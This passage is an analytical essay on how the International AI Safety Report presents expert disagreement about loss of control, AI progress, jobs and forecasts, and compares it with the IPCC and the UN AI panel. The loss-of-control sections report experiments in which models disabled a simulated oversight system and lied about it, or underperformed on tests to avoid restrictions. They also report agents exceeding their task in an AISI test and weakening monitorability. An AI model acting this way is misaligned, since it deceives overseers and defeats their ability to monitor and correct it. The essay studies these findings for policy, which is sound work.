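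The "evidence dilemma" is another reason. In the 2025 Report, Bengio illustrated it with students who use AI to cheat, a problem that went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for solid data would have got it only after cheating became normal. How much proof to demand depends on whether acting too early would be worse than acting too late, and scientists have no special authority to decide that.

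A single verdict could hide this choice. If the writers called loss of control "unlikely", many ministers would take that as a reason to wait, although even a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster might justify a lot of preparation. Describing the disagreement therefore fits better with the rule against policy recommendations. It still affects policy, because a busy minister who reads that the experts disagree may conclude that nobody knows anything and do nothing.

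Bengio mentioned one partial solution, the frameworks that some companies and governments are developing to trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

### How the writers describe a disagreement

The writers use five main devices:

- They declare a consensus. In 2025 Bengio reported "broad consensus" that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control.
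- They set out a range of views. In the same edition, he wrote that experts thought AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly".
- They name the assumption that divides the camps. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues traced part of the dispute over jobs to "differing assumptions" about whether AI will one day do almost all work more cheaply than people.
- They mark gaps in the evidence. On jobs, they found "limited data on AI adoption and its links to employment outcomes".
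- They present scenarios and forecasts, which were new in 2026. They called the four scenarios for 2030 "all plausible".

Naming the assumption behind a disagreement is usually the most helpful way to report it, because a minister then knows what to watch, which a range of views alone doesn't show. For example, if economists disagree about wages because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, new evidence about AI's abilities should narrow the dispute.

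A declared consensus can be on a weak claim that researchers would usually accept, such as that more research would help. In his key findings for 2025, Bengio reported a "broad consensus among researchers" that progress on certain questions "would be helpful". The questions included how fast AI will advance, how models work internally and how to make them behave reliably.

### The scenarios and forecasts of 2026

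The OECD developed the four scenarios from expert opinion and published evidence, and worked with the Report's team to include them. Each describes AI in 2030, a path that could lead there, and a historical comparison.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
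| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and deal with other people in limited ways | Antibiotics, which researchers discovered more slowly after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators on many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, like remote employees | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

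Bengio and colleagues attached no probabilities to the four scenarios and found "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". The scenarios cover almost everything between a plateau and human-level AI, so hardly any outcome could prove them wrong. That makes them poor predictions but reasonable planning tools. For example, an education minister can ask whether a new curriculum would still make sense in each scenario.

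The numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute are easier to check. One concerned FrontierMath, a test of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Anyone can compare these figures with published scores to see whether the experts were wrong. Bengio and colleagues could have made the forecast more informative by printing the spread of answers as well as the midpoint.

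The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement best when it cites a pilot study on whether AI could speed up its own development. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while "superforecasters", generalists skilled at prediction, gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This figure presumably comes from the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%.

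A reader can see from these numbers how far apart the groups are and what might bring them together. Both groups thought the acceleration less likely than not, which a reader would not learn from a phrase such as "experts disagree". If AI systems start to beat researchers on month-long projects, a minister will also know that at least some of the doubters had named this as a reason to change their minds.

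But more numbers do not always make the text clearer. In a summary box, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they wrote that it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continued. At their estimated rate of fivefold growth a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five. They did not explain the difference, and a reader could easily mistake it for a dispute between experts.

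### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control is a good test of principle 8 because experts disagree sharply about it and every edition has a section on it. The section's wording has changed across editions more than a casual reader might notice.

| | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it means | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" |
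| Current systems | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk | "Experts agree" that they are not capable enough | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but not enough of them |
| Views on the risk | Implausible, likely, or a low-likelihood risk that deserves consideration | Implausible, likely, or "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
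| Why experts differ | Whether capable agents will arrive in the medium term, and whether safeguards will be ready | Whether AI will be able to undermine control, and whether it would do so | What AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it |
| Main evidence | Mathematical models and a few early experiments | Mathematical models, company tests and examples of misbehaviour | Mostly laboratory experiments |

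All three editions state that the systems of their time could not escape human control, and that the consequences of losing control could be severe. Experts disagree about what will happen as AI improves.

In the first two editions, much of the case for concern came from mathematical models of machines that pursue goals. These models support Russell's argument that a capable machine with the wrong objective would have a reason to resist human control. In 2025 Bengio described this result but wrote that some key models "wrongly assume" that a system is equally likely to learn any of the possible lessons from its training. Developers can influence which lessons it learns. This passage applies principle 8 well, since the reader gets the argument and can see exactly where a sceptic would dispute it.

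The 2026 section replaces most of the mathematics with experiments. Bengio and colleagues described models that, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight system and then lied about it. Other models did worse than usual on ability tests when researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. The section also includes evidence on the other side. Models could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. When models misbehaved in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

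This is better evidence than a theorem about hypothetical machines, but a model that disables a simulated monitor after a researcher tells it to succeed at all costs may behave quite differently in an ordinary office. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could not yet tell how the behaviour of today's models would carry over to more capable systems.

The 2026 edition also explains the disagreement more fully by adding the setting where people use AI as a separate factor. This covers how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. A model that answers customers' questions has fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that can rent servers. A government can choose what to let AI control even if it cannot decide which experts are right about future AI.

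But the 2026 edition describes the camps less precisely. The 2024 and 2025 editions distinguished people who thought loss of control was likely from people who thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to prepare for. The 2026 edition puts them in one group, so someone who expects a catastrophe seems to hold the same view as someone who gives it a 2% chance but wants precautions. It does not explain the change. The merger may just be a result of shortening the text, but it removed the distinction that a minister deciding how much to spend would most want to know.

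The 2026 section also calls the timeline for loss of control uncertain, but lacks a useful link to the dispute over the pace of AI progress. In 2025 Bengio wrote that if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI becoming capable of escaping control within several years, but that if progress was slower, this was unlikely to happen so soon. A reader with a view on the pace of progress could work out what it implied for loss of control.

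Bengio and colleagues also dropped the claim of consensus about current systems. They still wrote that these systems could not escape control, but they stated it as fact rather than as the view of experts. They may have thought it too obvious to need support, or the agreement may have weakened as laboratory evidence accumulated. Under Principle 8, readers should not have to guess which.

The evidence presented on whether misbehaviour gets worse as AI improves became more one-sided. In 2025 Bengio reported some evidence that more capable systems were better at exploiting mistakes in their training, but he also noted that training on human feedback had greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, such as offensive answers. The 2026 section keeps the evidence about exploiting mistakes but omits this improvement. A sceptic could fairly criticise the omission, although the section does describe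 promising research on safeguards.

The reports also differed in how they described the 2023 statement on extinction. The Interim Report cited its several hundred signatories but pointed out that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 report said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. That is probably true of many of them, including Bengio, but the earlier wording was closer to what they had signed.

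### The pace of progress and jobs

According to Bengio in 2024, one main question behind the dispute over the pace of AI progress was whether more data, more computing power and refinements of existing techniques would be enough, or whether AI needed new breakthroughs. Researchers who thought it needed breakthroughs argued that current systems lacked common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. If they were right, human-level AI might take many years, because breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict.

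By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had shifted their main focus to whether shortages of data, energy or money would slow AI progress, and whether AI would speed up AI research. These are better questions for a government, because officials can track investment in data centres and electricity supply much more easily than they can measure whether a machine has common sense.

The Report's account of jobs is its clearest example of naming the assumption behind a disagreement. If AI takes over translation, translators may find other work as long as people remain better or cheaper at some tasks, especially if the savings from AI increase demand for those tasks. But if AI eventually does nearly everything more cheaply, there may be too little other work for them. Two economists with the same theory of labour markets can therefore reach opposite conclusions about wages if they disagree about how much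 AI will eventually be able to do.

The early data on employment did not settle the matter, because they gave both optimists and pessimists some support. Bengio and colleagues cited studies from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that most studies estimate how exposed a job is to AI because researchers have little data on who uses it.

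The wording about economists also changed. In the summaries of the Interim and 2025 Reports, "many economists" expected new jobs and rising demand elsewhere to offset potential losses, perhaps completely. In the 2026 summary, "some" economists expected this and "others" feared significantly lower employment and wages. The writers cited no poll showing that economists became more pessimistic during 2025, so readers cannot tell whether opinion changed or an editor preferred a more balanced sentence.

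### How many is "some"?

If a report says only that some experts think loss of control is implausible and others think it is likely, a small minority can look like half the field. That description would be accurate whether a poll of 100 experts split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

"Likely" is also vague, because the loss-of-control sections don't give it a probability range, whereas the IPCC gives a range for each of its likelihood terms. Readers therefore can't tell whether an expert who considers a risk "likely" and another who considers it "modest" are five percentage points apart or fifty.

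The reference list names some of the experts on each side. The main text of the 2026 report cites six sources for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are not. These counts don't measure how common each view is among experts, because people who dismiss a risk have less reason to write papers about it, and the writers chose which papers to cite.

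Surveys are a more direct way to find out. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field noted that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had put it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had put it close to zero. The phrase "some experts" could therefore cover people with very different estimates.

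Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Participants rated nine statements, five of which are in the table, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
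|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

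The phrase "some experts" omits information that these answers contain. A large majority thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and more than two-fifths thought people overstated those risks, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have held both views. The views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but describing experts as two opposing camps hides this overlap.

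Field also offered an explanation for the disagreement. People who thought they could always switch AI off also tended to think that it would remain a tool without goals of its own, and that others exaggerated the dangers. People who expected AI to try to preserve itself tended to worry more. Field called these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field's explanation resembles the 2026 Report's claim that experts disagree partly about how AI will tend to behave, but Field reached it by asking experts.

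The sample has serious weaknesses. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to respond, as Field acknowledged. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. The large gap between safety researchers and everyone else therefore depends on very few people.

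Field cites a larger survey, by the research group AI Impacts, of thousands of NeurIPS authors. Roughly 40% saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Even in a large survey, answers depend on how the survey defines advanced AI, and they can go out of date quickly. The release of ChatGPT, for example, changed many researchers' expectations.

### Is a headcount worth having?

The writers' best defence is that ministers would learn little from a count of opinions if most of the people counted knew little about the question. Someone who excels at improving the accuracy of image recognition may never have thought about whether a future machine would resist being switched off. In the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that expert opinion on loss of control could provide some guidance, but that it "cannot replace research".

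Field's results support this. Only 21% of participants knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. This is the idea that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources, and it is a major part of the case for worrying about loss of control. Among participants who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people, 15% thought they could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

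Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23. Worry may also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages, three that warned about advanced technology and one that served as a comparison, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't suggest that sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

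Restricting a survey to people who know the arguments well would create a different bias, since many of them entered the field because they found those arguments convincing. Similarly, a survey of theologians would probably find strong support for the existence of God. It is therefore better to publish the answers of several groups separately, as the pilot study of AI progress did with its specialists and generalists.

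The weakness of headcounts does not justify vague ones. A writer who chooses between "some", "many" and "most" is making a claim about numbers. In the introduction to the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues made such a claim when they wrote that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". The claim is surely right, but they gave no source for it.

The Secretariat could have started by asking each contributor for a probability of loss of control by a given date and publishing the anonymous answers by role, leaving out the Panel if governments objected. The writers and Senior Advisers of the 2026 Report alone numbered 57, and they had access to the drafts, so few of them would have been unfamiliar with the arguments. Bengio chose these people, so the results would not represent the whole field, but readers would at least know whether "some experts" meant five or 50 of the people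 behind the text.

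## Whether the Report's statements held up

Some of the Report's statements about AI can now be checked against later events. A statement about the AI of its day must be judged by the systems that existed when the writers finished. For example, in 2025 Bengio reported a consensus that the systems of the time could not escape human control, and an escape in 2027 would not make that false. Later events can prove a statement about the future wrong only if it rules something out.

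### What "most experts agree" AI cannot do

The 2026 Report lists five tasks that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI cannot perform. These are completing multi-day projects independently, very reliably avoiding false statements, doing useful physical work such as housework, solving maths and science problems that need novel insight, and performing as well in languages with little online presence as in English.

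The line about maths was out of date within eight months. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Benjamin Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

This does not show that the table was wrong about the systems of November 2025. But the claim was doubtful even then, because the same chapter describes AI systems that had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs, which is hard to do without some new insight. Bengio and colleagues cited no survey for the table, so readers cannot tell how many experts agreed with each line.

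In October 2026, the latest edition still contained the table, written in the present tense, and no Key Update had corrected it.

### The o3 results

OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model in December 2024, after the writers had stopped adding evidence to the 2025 Report. In the note he added before publication, Bengio charted o3 against earlier models on four tests: FrontierMath; AIME, a maths competition for elite students; SWE-bench, which uses real software engineering tasks; and ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

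Bengio wrote that o3 outperformed many human experts on some but not all of the tests. He also acknowledged that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, evidently ARC-AGI, that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He did not give a date or a probability for that expectation, so nobody can say how far off the experts were.

The rest of the note was careful. Bengio pointed out that the public had no information about o3's abilities outside tests, and that nothing confirmed or ruled out major new risks. But he thought the test results were evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They also suggested that developers could overcome earlier limitations by letting a model use more computing power on each problem (inference scaling). This made models more expensive to run, but he cited DeepSeek's R1, released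 that January, as a sign that researchers were cutting the cost.

Those judgments have held up well. By the time of the 2026 Report, several developers had adopted inference scaling, and models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The 2025 executive summary had already described inference scaling as something that might speed up progress.

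The 2025 key findings contained very few firm claims about the pace of progress, and this caution avoided at least one error. A declared consensus that ARC-AGI would remain hard for AI for years would have been wrong before the Report was published.

### From slow to extremely rapid

In 2024, Bengio reported that some experts expected progress to slow, while others took seriously the possibility that it would be extremely rapid. A year later, he wrote that advances in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid".

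The experts who expected a slowdown were wrong about the next two years. By September 2026, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Its score was higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

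None of this contradicts the 2025 range, because only a complete standstill could have. Bengio did not define "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid", so readers cannot tell which of the three occurred. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues compared the 2025 Report with events and found that events were "largely" consistent with its "rapid AI progress trajectories". They did not add that the same events counted against the experts who had expected a slowdown, which is what a minister would most want to know.

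Even so, the range probably served ministers better than a single best guess would have. In a December 2024 survey, as the writers were finishing, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054, some 28 years too late. If Bengio had printed only the median forecast, he would have passed on the field's mistake and made it look precise. Ministers could at least see from the range that much faster progress was possible.

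### A hundred times the computing power

In the 2025 executive summary, Bengio also projected that if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power of the largest models of 2023. The projection follows from the annual growth rate, which he put at about fourfold. That rate gives a 64-fold increase over three years, while the fivefold rate in the 2026 Report gives a 125-fold increase.

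Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Common estimates for the largest models of 2023 range from about 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A hundredfold increase would therefore require training a model with at least 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

The most useful public figures come from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), gave data on how the company's models had improved in training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted from this data that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably fewer. That is at most about five times the 2023 level.

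The projection may still come true. Bengio wrote of "some" models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so the largest may have used more compute. Other developers may also have trained a larger model. But the chip supply has grown more slowly than the projection requires. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single training run can still grow fourfold a year for a while, but only by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

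Bengio made the projection conditional on the trend continuing, so he will not strictly have been wrong if it fails. The more important lesson for ministers is that AI's abilities grew faster than most forecasters expected while many leading models were trained with far less computing power than the trend suggested. Anyone who had used training compute as an early warning of new capabilities would have been unprepared.

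### Decades away or a few years

Bengio described another split in the 2025 key findings. Some experts thought risks such as large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were "decades away". Others thought AI could cause society-wide harm "within the next few years".

The evidence on these risks has since developed very differently:

- **Hacking.** It is hard to call this decades away. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.
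- **Biological attacks.** In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons, as Bengio and colleagues reported. This is a reason for concern, but not evidence of an attack.
- **Jobs.** Here the patient side has done better so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none.
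- **Loss of control.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a worrying incident in August 2026. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In December the institute also published a report on monitoring, which is how people catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

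That makes it harder to be confident that loss of control is decades away. But an agent that exceeds its instructions during a test is still far from one that nobody can stop, and although weaker monitoring is a reason to expect trouble, it doesn't show that trouble has already occurred.

Nobody can score the 2025 sentence as a whole, because someone who was right about jobs and wrong about hacking would fit on both sides of it. The sentence also has no end date, so if nothing terrible has happened by 2029, the worried experts can reasonably reply that they only said "a few years".

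### The forecasts in the 2026 Report

The 2026 forecasts are much easier to check, and the one about maths soon proved too low. The median forecasts that Bengio and colleagues cited for FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems were 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI passed both scores within eight months of publication. Todd seems to give scores for the whole benchmark, which includes harder problems, so scores on the undergraduate-level problems are unlikely to be lower.

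Other forecasts that Todd reviewed in October 2026 were also too slow:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
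| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted progress that was too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

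The third row in the table also bears on a projection in the 2026 Report, which said that AI could complete half-hour software tasks 80% of the time and that the length of such tasks was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, reaching three hours would take a little over two and a half doublings, or about 18 months. AI reached three hours less than five months after the Report's cutoff, although the half-hour figure was probably already a few months old at the cutoff.

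Todd is not a neutral judge. He chose which forecasts to review, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he listed his own misses, and his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results and judged most of them "pretty good". The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most of his panel, had forecast only 32% on FrontierMath for a full year later. An "experts' forecast" in a report may therefore reflect who answered the survey as much as it reflects AI progress.

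### What a fair test would need

A testable statement about the future needs a probability, a deadline and an outcome that both sides of a disagreement would recognise. It should also name the group that holds the view. "Some think that such risks are decades away" has none of these. The writers could have asked the Senior Advisers how likely it was that an AI-enabled cyberattack would cause more than $10 billion in damage by the end of 2028, and printed the range of answers.

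They could then have scored the answers. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The pilot study of AI progress in the 2026 Report would suit this method. Specialists gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' progress in two. If it does, the specialists will score 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85. If it does not, they will score 0.04 and about 0.01. One result proves little, but over dozens of questions, readers would learn whose forecasts to trust. However, the 2026 Report gives the deadline for this forecast only as "the next few years", so it is unclear when to score it.

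Grading old predictions is not difficult. The annual State of AI Report, a separate publication on the industry, ends with about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Such a record might be embarrassing for a government-backed assessment, but it could be more useful to ministers than another list of plausible scenarios.

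Probabilities would not suit every question. A forecast about human extinction cannot be scored in time to be useful, so the writers would need earlier signs, such as whether AI agents can evade a monitor in a standard test.

The evidence may also be secret, and even a forecast with a clear deadline is of limited use if only an AI company knows whether it came true. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding bears directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development, a question the 2026 Report left open. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

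## How the climate panel and the UN's AI panel do it

When the UK government published the Report's rules in February 2024, it described their principles as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The IPCC's influence is clearest in broad aims such as objectivity and transparency, but the two bodies' procedures differ at almost every step. The UN's panel on AI works differently from both the Report and the IPCC.

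| | The Report | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Chair | Scientists whom governments elect, choosing from nominees | The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | The Chair | Governments, line by line for the summary | The panel's 40 members |
| How dissent appears | Under the 2024 rules, as a Panel member's differing view | As a differing view, if a government asks | No published rule |
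| How long it takes | Three months to a year | Six to seven years for a full cycle | Three months for the first report, then yearly |

### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments. They elect a Bureau of 34 scientists to oversee the work, and they agree on an outline before anyone starts writing. Each of the three main volumes of an assessment then goes through roughly these steps:

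1. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Bureau members choose among the nominees, aiming for a mix of disciplines, regions, men and women, and newcomers and veterans. For the last full assessment they chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
2. The authors write a first draft, and anyone who declares relevant expertise can comment on it.
3. Experts and governments comment on a second draft. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with every substantive comment.
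4. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of a summary for policymakers.
5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the full volume as a whole, without editing it.
6. The IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

The climate panel's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who received 78,007 comments on their drafts. Anyone who suspects that an oil-producing state weakened a sentence can look up what that state wrote and how the authors answered. The Report does not provide a record of comments and replies.

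During the approval meeting, delegates can ask for changes to any sentence of the summary, but the authors have to confirm that the new wording matches the full volume. The authors can therefore block false statements, but they can't stop delegates from removing true ones they dislike. In April 2014, for example, governments meeting in Berlin cut several figures from the summary of a volume on reducing emissions. The figures, which grouped countries' emissions by income, stayed in the full volume, which far fewer people read.

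Under the IPCC's principles, if governments cannot agree, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". The Report's 2024 rules use the same term, so the British drafters probably borrowed it. The IPCC puts scientific objections in the report itself and objections about policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. Under that system, Ireland's complaint about the tone of the Interim Report might have gone into the meeting record.

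Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts a full IPCC cycle at six to seven years and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A single volume is quicker, but the 2021 volume still took more than three years from early 2018, when the Bureau chose its authors. At that pace, a report on AI that began straight after the Bletchley summit would still be unfinished. The 2021 volume left out papers that journals accepted after January 2021, about six months before publication. The cutoff for the 2026 Report was about nine weeks before publication.

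### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors also have to follow a 2010 guidance note on uncertainty, which gives them two scales, including one for likelihood, the probability of an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

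The ranges overlap on purpose, so "likely" covers everything from 66% upwards. The scale has a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for at least 95%.

The second scale is confidence, which measures how far to trust a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between sources as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The levels have no percentages, because an author can be very confident that something is unlikely.

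The 2025 Report's sentence about loss of control, which experts variously saw as implausible, likely or "a modest-likelihood risk", shows what these scales would demand. An IPCC author might try this instead:

> It is unlikely that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control by 2040, with no clear path to regaining control (low confidence).

To write that, the team would have had to choose a deadline, decide whether to assume that safeguards will improve, and commit to a probability of no more than 33%. Most experts in the "implausible" and "modest" groups could probably accept that limit, but those who think loss of control is likely would dispute it. A range of 0 to 33% is also too wide to help a minister decide how much to spend on prevention. "Very unlikely" would lower the ceiling to 10%, but it would probably start the argument that the team avoided with the original sentence.

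An IPCC reviewer would also object to the combination of terms. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and this sentence admits to low confidence. A stricter version would leave out the probability:

> AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control (limited evidence, low agreement).

A minister reading this version would learn that the research is thin and that the sources conflict, which "some experts" does not convey, but would get no idea of the odds. Bengio could have printed it without settling the dispute, though he would still have had to decide that the evidence was "limited" and defend that rating to reviewers.

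A label inside the sentence might also be kept when the sentence is quoted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which proposes a treaty, quotes the 2025 Report's phrase "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Its abstract attributes the warning to "leading experts". Readers don't learn until the introduction that experts disagree about how likely this outcome is.

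In experiments across 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. The Report's writers could do the same without adopting any other part of the IPCC's procedure.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025). The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

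The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. The General Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026.

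This competition was much more open than the selection of the Report's writers. The Philippine outlet Inquirer reported that the Trump administration still objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had picked the members, and refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because the UN's account lists the selection criteria but does not explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40. Despite the US objections, two American university professors are members.

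The UN panel's members come from a wider range of countries than the Report's writers do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists eight from Africa, although four of them teach at universities in Europe or North America. The Report's Panel has three African seats, whose holders only comment on drafts.

The UN was less strict about industry than Bengio, who barred company employees from applying to write the Interim Report. Oweke counts four UN panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The members' page lists people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. In a December brief, United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific panels use insights from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest. Making company employees full members, with a say over every finding, is a risky way to do that. The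 resolution requires candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest and members to keep those disclosures current, but it does not require the UN to publish them.

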